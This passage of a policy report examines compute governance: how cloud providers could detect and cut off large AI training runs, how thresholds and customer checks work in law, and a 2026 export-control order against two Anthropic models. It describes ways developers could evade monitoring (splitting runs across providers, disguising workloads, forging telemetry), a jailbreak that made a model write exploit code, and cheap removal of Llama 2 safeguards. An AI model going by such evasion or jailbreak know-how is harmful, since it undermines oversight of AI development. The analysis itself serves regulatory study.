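Suppliers can also act together against a single customer. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examines how this worked with Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with harassment campaigns. In August 2022, one of its members sent police a false report that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders. The activist launched a campaign to make technology companies drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected it against denial-of-service attacks, dropped the forum on 3 September. Other security and domain companies followed, as did some of the roughly 15 networks at the core of the internet.

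This action took Kiwi Farms completely offline twice, for about a week each time. The researchers analysed ten million posts, half a million messages on the chat service Telegram and estimates of web traffic. Members moved to Telegram during the outages and returned when the forum did. Activity on the forum's main rival did not change significantly. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. Around 87% of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members.

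The campaign halved the forum's activity for months, a better result than most police operations achieved. But the campaigners lost interest within weeks, and the owner restored the site and moved it to a hosting company he had founded. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that a series of court orders against individual suppliers would probably not be very effective unless the authorities could also stop the people who maintain the site.

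The results seem to depend mainly on how easily people could replace what they lost. A market, a website or a control server costs little to set up, and the operator can restore the contents from a backup. A shared supplier takes longer to replace, because many customers have to find an alternative at once. But where alternatives were plentiful, taking down a supplier disrupted its customers for months at most.

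### How a data centre differs from a website

A large AI cluster is much harder to replace than a website, which is the main reason to expect a shutdown to last longer against a compute provider. On the assumptions used earlier, training a model with 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 39 days. If the developer lost those chips and could find only 20,000 elsewhere, the same training would take 195 days. A provider that lost its data centre would need new chips, a new site and a new grid connection, none of which can be restored from a backup.

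The advantage is greatest during training, since a finished model can run elsewhere on far fewer chips. Training may also become easier to move. Sastry and colleagues note that more efficient communication between chips could let developers split one training run across several smaller data centres. The developer in the example could then combine five separate batches of 20,000 chips and lose hardly any time. Sastry and colleagues argue that even as algorithms improve, governments could still regulate the most advanced models through compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models.

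Customers differ in how easily they could move. A drug dealer needs only an account on another market, and a customer who rents a few hundred chips could probably switch within days. A leading AI developer would have to find tens of thousands of chips that nobody else is using, in an industry where five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Closing a provider would therefore disrupt large training runs the most, which are the runs that compute thresholds are meant to catch. But the largest developers already rent from several providers, so closing one would remove only part of their supply. A rich enough developer could also build its own data centres, as the owner of Kiwi Farms set up his own host, though at vastly greater cost.

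Displacement can even be a success when a regulator shuts down a compute provider. If a customer moves from a cloud company that refuses to check identities to one that checks them, the regulator has got what it wanted. By contrast, police gain little when a dealer moves from one drug market to another, because the second market is illegal too. Shutting down a compute provider fails only if its customers go to another provider that ignores the rules, perhaps in another country. To judge whether a shutdown worked, a regulator would therefore need to know where customers went and whether anyone checked them there, not just how many moved.

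Large data centres are also easy to find. Dutch police needed a tip about a server's location and a year-long investigation before they could take over Hansa, whereas a regulator can look up the address of a major data centre. This makes closure more practical, but closure is also harder to justify because regulators have other options. Unlike the anonymous operator of a malicious website, a cloud company has known directors, bank accounts and property, so a regulator can inspect it, fine it or take it to court before considering closure.

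The comparison is weakest on lawfulness. Silk Road existed to help people break the law, so closing it disrupted very little lawful activity. Most of a cloud company's business is lawful, and closing the company would also cut off customers who had broken no rule. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy accounts for 10% of US economic output and warn that burdens on access to compute could have real economic costs. Much of that output is unrelated to AI but often depends on the same companies.

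Lawfulness also affects how people respond to a shutdown. The operators who rebuilt their attack services within hours had already accepted the risk of prison. A company with shareholders and government contracts has much more to lose by defying an order, and so do most of its customers. They are less likely to reopen under another name, which is a reason to expect the effect to last longer than in the takedown studies. For the same reason, a milder penalty might have been enough to make them comply.

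### The case for and against the comparison

For supporters of shutdown, McColo is a better example than an illegal drug market. The hosting company's customers harmed people all over the world, and complaints to it had achieved nothing. Disconnecting it cut spam by more than half for a time, even though replacement servers were cheap. A compute provider that rents large clusters to anyone without checks could be a similar target, and its customers would have far more trouble finding replacements. A delay of a few months might also matter more than it did with spam, because it could stop a dangerous model before training finished or give investigators time to find out who was behind it. On this view, the studies understate what a regulator could achieve by closing such a provider.

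The problem with this argument is that it relies on the differences between the two cases. Closing a data centre looks promising because advanced chips are scarce and large buildings are hard to hide, and a regulator could see that without knowing anything about websites. Past takedowns do provide practical evidence, but most of it is discouraging. The effects usually lasted only weeks, against targets with little or no lawful business to protect. McColo is comparable only to a provider that serves many harmful customers and ignores complaints about them, not to a cloud company that has checked its customers against last year's threshold.

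The comparison with takedowns fits better when a provider cuts off one customer. The provider can do this without harming its other customers, and a customer who needs a very large cluster will struggle to find another. The objections to the comparison seem stronger when a regulator closes a whole provider. Authorities often took down websites because they had no other way to reach the people responsible, but a regulator can usually reach a cloud company.

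## What can a compute provider see and switch off?

A cloud company can cut off a customer for breaking a rule only if it notices the breach or a regulator points it out. What it can notice depends largely on records it already keeps for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use these records, and the provider's control over its machines, to enforce AI rules.

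"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes four roles for compute providers. As securers, they protect data centres and networks so that outsiders cannot steal models. As record keepers, they log who used how much compute, so that investigators can consult the records after an incident. As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it declared. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers that break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

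In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered record keeping and account suspension highly feasible because providers were already doing both. They thought providers could probably also work out what type of job a customer was running and how much compute it used. But a provider could not check which data went into a model, or whether the developer had tested it, without reading the customer's code or data, which providers normally promise not to do. For the same reason, a provider may not know which of a customer's jobs is running a particular model, so it might have to suspend the whole account to switch that model off.

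### Telling training from everyday use

A provider knows how many chips a customer has reserved, of what type and for how long, and how the chips are connected. Customers can hardly falsify this, because the provider allocates the chips. Providers also measure power use and network traffic to keep their machines working, and some record how busy each chip is.

These measurements differ between training and everyday use. In a large training run, the chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and need little contact with the internet. A finished model that answers users' requests has a less regular workload and constantly exchanges data with outside computers. The precision of the numbers used in the calculations is an unreliable clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have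 trained large models with low-precision numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precision than everyday use.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a test in which the provider compares a job's total compute, its compute per second and the speed of the connections between its servers with a preset limit for each. If the job exceeds all three limits, the provider treats it as training. If it exceeds only one or two, the provider marks it as possible training and looks more closely.

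More elaborate methods use software that learns from examples. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They took nine routine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, usually from 30 seconds of readings. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs when the software had not seen the disguise before.

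The software also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training samples. Because most jobs are not large training runs, even this rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. If a provider checked 1,000 jobs and 20 of them were training, it would get about 30 false alarms. Watching each job for longer should help, unless the software keeps making the same mistake about it. The experiments also used at most eight chips at a time, so they are weak evidence of the error rates on a cluster of 30,000. A flag of this kind seems good enough to justify asking the customer about the job, but not cutting them off.

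### A training run, day by day

To estimate how much compute a customer has used, the provider multiplies four numbers:

compute used = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The provider can assume a typical value or estimate the real one from measurements of the chips, their memory traffic or their power use.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. Assume a utilisation of 40%, compared with 30% in the earlier examples.

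operations per chip per day = 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19

chip-days needed = 10^26 ÷ (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million

On 30,000 chips, the run takes about 97 days. Heim and colleagues say the same total number of operations requires 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the peak speed used here, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so this hardware estimate looks too high.

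The provider can first act before the run begins, because the customer has to reserve 30,000 connected chips for more than three months. Very few customers would place such an order. At full speed those chips would reach 10^26 operations in 39 days, so the provider knows from the order alone that the customer could cross a threshold set at that level. It could refuse access until the customer proves that it has notified the government, as Heim and colleagues suggest.

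The provider could recognise the run as training on its first day. If the customer had declared a chatbot service, the provider could ask for an explanation and limit the number of chips until it got one. The total computation used grows by roughly 10^24 operations a day, or 1% of the final amount. It passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on about day 10 and reaches the halfway point on day 49. A provider that waited for the total to reach 10^26 would act on day 97, when the model was finished. When a provider must act therefore depends both on the threshold governments set and on whether the duty to act begins with the reservation or with the running total.

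The total also covers everything the customer did, so a customer could use 10^26 operations without spending that many on training any single model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into research and experiments, not final training runs. To find out how much went into one model, the provider would have to match the compute to individual jobs or ask the customer for evidence.

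### When several providers each see a part

Suppose the developer rents 10,000 chips from each of three providers instead. Each provider records about 3.3 × 10^25 operations over the 97 days, so none sees the full 10^26. A provider can combine the records of all its own data centres, but it cannot see those of its competitors. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think this splitting is hard to detect unless providers share information. The same problem arises when a developer trains for a month with one provider and then moves the partly trained model to another.

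Seferis and Fist would have providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of names. The central body would add up the computation used by a customer's consecutive jobs, and by simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. Providers would have to report jobs far smaller than the legal threshold, or the parts of a split job would never reach the central body. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest looking at jobs of 10^24 or more.

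They also want a limit on compute per second, low enough that a developer who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a leading model. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes only about 2,700 of the chips in the example. Each of the three reservations would exceed that limit on its own, which is a considerable advantage. But many customers who were not training anything large would exceed it too, and someone would have to inspect them.

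Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they reasoned from assumptions and did not test the method on real providers' records. One assumption is that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. Another is that providers share reports, though Seferis and Fist say this happens only in part. Detection from pooled reports also requires knowing when two accounts belong to the same developer, and customers can give false identity details.

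Their method could fail if separate clusters could train one model while exchanging almost no data. Researchers have cut the necessary communication by a factor of about 500, but in experiments that used only four servers of eight chips each. Ansari notes that startups have since trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those runs are a large advance but are still far smaller than one on 30,000 chips.

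Heim and colleagues are less worried about splitting. They argue that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part below a threshold set just above existing models. This argument holds only for models that far exceed the threshold, because a model that exceeds it by half could be split between two providers.

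### Cutting a customer off

Heim and colleagues list some mild measures, such as slowing a customer's access, giving it fewer chips or stopping only the job that caused concern. They do not set out a procedure for a full cut-off, but a cloud company's ordinary controls suggest five steps. The times below are rough and are measured from when staff give the command. Deciding to give it could take far longer.

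| Step | What stops | What remains | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | New reservations and new jobs | Stored data, and often jobs already running | Minutes |
| Withdraw credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access | The customer's control over its machines | Stored data and running jobs | Minutes, or hours if temporary keys have to expire |
| Halt jobs | Training, or answers to users | Stored data, but not the contents of memory | Seconds to minutes |
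| Isolate the network | Contact with the internet, between servers, or both | Stored data and the contents of memory | Seconds to minutes |
| Power down | Everything on the affected machines | Stored data, but not the contents of memory | Seconds if abrupt, longer if orderly |

Halting a training run destroys very little work. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run. If the developer in the example saved one every hour, a sudden halt would lose at most 30,000 of about 70 million chip-hours. The developer could continue from the last checkpoint if the provider restored access, or on other chips if the developer had kept a copy outside the provider's systems.

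The best order of steps depends on what the regulator fears. Suspending the account first would warn the customer, who might use the remaining time to copy the model to another provider. Cutting the internet connection first would prevent this and take a public service offline immediately. It would not necessarily stop training, which can continue inside the data centre as long as the servers can reach each other. If investigators need evidence from the machines' memory, they have to copy it before anyone halts the jobs or turns off the power.

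Network isolation also works where the provider has little other control. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they run all the software themselves. Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network. The provider can also cut the power, but if other customers share the building, staff have to be careful about which machines they turn off.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that a public service is easier to move to another provider than a training run, whose chips must work closely together. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic already has software that distributes its work across different chips at several cloud companies. This partly serves to reduce its dependence on any single supplier. If one supplier cut it off, Anthropic could presumably move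 some of its users' requests to others with spare capacity.

### Developers that supply themselves

When a developer owns its data centres, the compute provider that should report a violation is also the company committing it. Heim and colleagues include such companies in their definition of compute providers, so that no developer can escape the rules by calling its compute use internal. But they accept that verification and enforcement are weaker in these cases, and suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. They also raise the possibility of licensing providers.

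This situation is common among leading developers. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five of them used at the end of 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of H100 chips:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Parent company |
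| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Parent company |

The three developers that rely mainly on a parent company account for about half of the total. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. According to Epoch AI, five companies now own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Around the end of September it began signing contracts for a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centres. Partners will find the sites and power, manage the buildings and lease the compute to Anthropic for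 five years for $125.2 billion. An outside company could therefore still turn off the power. It is less clear whether that company would know what Anthropic was running, because a landlord with one large tenant has less need to monitor individual jobs than a cloud company with thousands of customers.

Even a compute provider that is separate from the AI developer may not be impartial. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the data centre. SpaceX also develops a competing model, Grok. It therefore has a financial reason to overlook a violation by Anthropic and a competitive reason to report one too eagerly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a similar position because they supply Anthropic, compete with it and have invested in it.

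A regulator that does not trust the operator could install its own sensors, because an owner who controls all the software could forge the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, everyday AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Fitting such probes throughout a large data centre would require physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site.

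A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When operators used the most effective disguise in the study, a full day's readings still revealed at least 87% of runs. A real data centre could be harder to monitor, because these results come from simulated power data and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

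With sensors, a regulator could detect training but would still need the owner, the landlord or the electricity company to stop it. Chips that a regulator could disable remotely would remove that dependence. Sastry and colleagues called this option speculative in 2024, and it has not advanced far. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2025 proposal for chips with built-in software that lets them run only with a licence. They also say that engineers have yet to build hardware that stops an owner from forging a chip's readings, and a remote off switch would need at least as much protection against tampering.

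## What would put a provider in breach, and who updates the thresholds?

A compute provider that notices a very large training run and does nothing is in breach only if a law required it to act, and few laws do. The best-known compute thresholds apply to AI developers, not the companies that rent out chips, and the main American attempt to impose duties on those companies has apparently not gone beyond a proposal.

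### Customer checks for rented compute

The idea of making cloud companies identify their customers began as a response to computer crime. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers.

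Egan and Heim (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which Sastry and colleagues cite when they suggest making access to compute depend on an audit. Egan and Heim wanted providers to keep records on customers above a compute threshold and report high-risk ones to the government, which they argued would be more precise than restricting chip sales. They wanted the threshold to be "dynamic", so that it would keep pace with the most advanced models and exempt other customers. In October 2023, the same month the paper was published, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called for reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models.

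The Commerce Department combined the two orders in a draft regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who controlled such a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They could have chosen their own methods, as long as those methods gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The checks would have had no compute threshold and would have applied even to free trials.

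The duty to report AI training would have depended on a threshold. A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run, including the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the chip type and the measures protecting the model's weights. The duty would have applied if the provider knew about the run, which included being aware of a high probability that it was happening or deliberately avoiding the facts. A provider would have found it hard to claim it didn't know about a run that appeared in its own bills.

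If the Commerce Secretary had reasonable grounds to think that a foreign person, or many people in a foreign country, used American IaaS for cyberattacks, the draft also let the Secretary prohibit their accounts or attach conditions to them. The Secretary first had to consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. A prohibition lapsed after 365 days unless the department renewed it.

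The timing was inconsistent. According to the explanatory notes, a prohibition would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule itself gave providers at least 180 days to comply. A 180-day period would let a customer start and finish the 97-day training run described earlier before the provider had to close the account.

The draft relied on fines and prison to punish providers that broke the rules. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Sastry and colleagues assume a price of $5.60 an hour for an H100 chip. At that price, the 94 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, so the penalty for one unreported run of that size could have exceeded $1 billion. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. The draft gave the department no general power to close a provider.

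Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. That revocation did not cover his own 2021 order, so the department could still have finalized the identity checks. It does not seem to have done so. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

Even a finished rule would have covered only foreign customers, so the government would have learned nothing from it about training by OpenAI or Anthropic. Heim and colleagues noted the restriction to foreign customers and proposed adding domestic ones above a threshold. In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader duty in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model,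 and to be able to shut down that customer's resources promptly.

One customer-check duty is in force, but it applies to compute providers through export licences. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Commerce Department will consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, rather than presuming refusal as it did before. The exporter must certify that the buyer will use rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep out prohibited remote users. The application must also commit the receiving data centre to limiting what it rents out. The department can put pressure on the foreign data centre mainly by controlling its access to future chips.

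### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Act calls the developer a "provider", but this duty does not fall on compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips.

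The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the EU's legislators have authorised it to adopt. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold if it is comparably capable. This makes an outdated threshold less damaging, because the Commission can deal with an obvious omission without waiting for a revision.

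California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations and also applies to developers, with the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the legislature can change the threshold, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. If the legislature accepted the first recommendation that year, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028.

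The 10^26 figure was already in Biden's 2023 order, which set a lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences because they might help someone design a weapon. The order let the Commerce Secretary replace these numbers. The draft rule for cloud companies contained no number and also left the decision to the Secretary, who would have published the technical conditions, and every later revision, as "interpretive rules".

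American agencies can issue interpretive rules without consulting the public, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could have revised its conditions quickly. But the Supreme Court repeated in 2015 that such rules lack the force of law, whereas the Bureau described its conditions as binding. A provider fined for not following a revision could have credibly argued that the revision never bound it.

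A newer American threshold measures chips instead of training. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

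one H100 = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit therefore affects much smaller customers than the training thresholds do, regardless of what those customers run. It also departs from the department's long-standing position. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, from 2009, the department held that selling cloud computing capacity was not subject to export controls.

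| Rule | Threshold | Who must act on it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | AI developers | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | AI developers | State legislature |
| US draft rule of 2024 | To be published later | IaaS providers | Commerce Secretary |
| US export rule of November 2026 | 12,000,000 units of processing performance | Chip exporters and data centres | Commerce Department |

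### Why a fixed number goes stale

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g every year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

Barnett's range for g, mentioned earlier, is 3 to 60. Suppose some dangerous capability takes exactly 10^26 operations today. The table shows the position two years later if g is 3, 10 or 60. The last column assumes H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

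| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed to train the model in 97 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 300 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

The highest rate seems unlikely to last for two years, but even at the lowest, a developer could reach the capability with about a ninth of the compute that the 10^26 threshold requires. A provider using that threshold would have no reason to look at the order.

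The threshold would still catch the largest training runs, so whether it has failed depends on its purpose. For a law meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, 10^26 might still be suitable after two years, or even too low. A law meant to prevent a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, would need to lower its threshold every year. A California proposal would cover dangerous models below 10^26.

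A count of training compute can also miss part of what makes a model capable. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and with more time to reason about each question. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards its total. The American draft rule suggested a condition based on the compute used to "pre-train" a model, which is the first stage of training and was formerly by far the largest. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning would exceed SB 53's threshold of 10^26, but not a threshold of 10^26 for pre-training alone.

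Training thresholds exclude the compute a finished model uses to reason about users' questions. Some harmful changes to a model also need very little compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Lowering the threshold would not help in that case, because no provider could usefully check everyone who rents a single chip.

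Companies also try to stay just below published thresholds. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, based partly on the speed of the chips' connections, Nvidia designed the A800, a chip for China with slower connections. The Commerce Department changed its criteria a year later.

The opposite complaint is that a fixed line will cover more and more ordinary firms as everyone uses more compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this worry when discussing customer checks, but reply that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, more than any start-up or university laboratory could spend. Their own price assumptions imply about $520 million, and their $100 million figure matches the smaller amount of compute they give for GPT-4. But prices fall, and if the cost per operation halved every two years from 2024, 10^26 operations would cost about $130 million in 2028.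 10^25 operations would then cost about $13 million, which many companies far from the forefront of AI could afford.

The same threshold can be too high to catch a known danger and too low to spare ordinary businesses, so a regulator cannot simply adjust it by a fixed percentage every year. For customer identity checks, though, a threshold that is too low does limited harm, since a legitimate company loses little by proving who it is. The EU and California place heavier duties on developers, so it would make sense to set a lower threshold for identity checks than for those duties, and to revise the two separately.

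### When using an old number becomes an offence

A provider that applies an outdated threshold is obeying the law until the regulator changes it. The remedy is to require the regulator to review its thresholds. Sastry and colleagues offer as a model the American programme that controls dangerous pathogens, which must by statute review its list at least every two years. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require its definitions to be revised annually.

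To prove that, a regulator would need a published change, a compliance date, a record of the threshold the provider used and an audit. In the earlier example of a threshold lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, suppose the regulator publishes the change on 1 March and gives providers until 1 June to comply, but one provider doesn't update its software until 15 July. A customer wants 5,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. Accepting that order unchecked would be a breach on 10 June but not on 10 May, when the provider still had time to comply.

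The published change to the threshold has to include the counting method as well as the number. If the provider assumed 25% utilisation instead of 40%, the same order would come to about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the new threshold. The regulator could not fairly punish the provider for this unless it had specified which utilisation figure to use.

The published rules also have to match the ones the regulator enforces. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued in January. It did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts were still valid. A regulator that leaves companies unsure which rules apply for 18 months would find it hard to justify punishing one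 for using the wrong version.

Sanctions lists are much stricter about dates. When the US Treasury adds a person to its main list, American firms generally have to stop dealing with that person immediately, and the Treasury can fine a firm that did not know about the change. An honest software error was enough to make Apple liable. In February 2015 the Treasury listed a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o. Apple checked its app developers against the new list, but its software failed to match "SIS d.o.o." with "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records. Apple kept paying the company for about two years, and in 2019 it settled the case for $466,912, a small penalty for a company of its size.

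Export controls vary more in how much notice they give. The January 2026 rule on sales to China took effect on the day the department published it, without public consultation, as the law on export controls allows. This did little harm because the rule mainly gave exporters a new opportunity. The November rule imposed a restriction and also took effect on publication, but data centres already serving the affected customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The department can also notify a company directly. In October 2023, it published tighter limits on chips with about 30 days' notice, then told Nvidia within a week that they applied to its data centre chips immediately.

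A revised compute threshold is easier to put into software than a list of names, because only one number changes. Dealing with existing customers who fall between the old and new thresholds takes longer, since the provider has to ask each of them for documents. A sensible rule would apply the new threshold to new orders within days and allow longer for current customers. In the example, the order of 10 May would still be running on 1 June, so the rule has to specify whether the provider must then check it. A long grace period for everyone would be risky, because a customer using 30,000 chips could perform more than 9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Since few companies can host training at that scale, the regulator could also notify each of them directly and require a reply, so that none could later claim to have missed the change.

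A regulator needs the provider's records because it cannot tell from the outside which threshold the provider's software uses. A useful log would record the threshold in force at each moment, who changed it, and the estimated compute and result for each order. The American draft rule did not require such a log, but it did require providers to certify every year that their customer checks complied with the rule, and it made false certification separately punishable. A provider that kept using an outdated threshold while certifying that it was up to date would therefore have committed a further offence, perhaps one easier to prove.

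The log would also help distinguish stalling from a mistake. If it shows that engineers prepared the change in May and managers held it back until July, the provider has little excuse. The draft made a similar distinction by reserving criminal penalties mainly for those who knowingly broke the rules.

Under the draft, the department could request an audit but did not have to. It could also inspect a provider's written procedures, which the provider had to hand over within ten days. But the written procedures may be correct even when the software that applies them is out of date. An auditor could test the software by placing an order that falls between the old and new thresholds and checking whether the provider asks who the customer is. These tests would have to be frequent, because a customer with 30,000 chips could finish three training runs of 10^26 operations each in the year between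 annual certifications.

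## Which existing laws can force an AI service or provider offline?

No US statute gives officials a general power to switch off an AI model. In June 2026, the government used export law, which mainly controls goods and technical information leaving the country, to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Both models went offline worldwide for almost three weeks. This is the closest real case to the scenario Sastry and colleagues imagined, in which regulators shut down a particular AI system at once. But the government addressed its order to the AI developer, and the companies supplying the computing power played only a minor part.

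### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but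 they usually concern specific buyers.

Lutnick's letter was much broader. Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export law generally counts anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident as a foreign person. The licence requirement therefore covered people living in the United States on temporary visas, including some of Anthropic's staff.

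Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power. In his letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models online.

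### Whether the order was justified

The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but did not explain what had prompted the order. A press report, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), attributed the order to a warning from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy and to concerns about unauthorised Chinese access and cybersecurity.

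The part about Amazon is the best documented. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which it thought was far too little to justify a recall. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop leading developers from releasing new models. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an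 open letter supporting the company.

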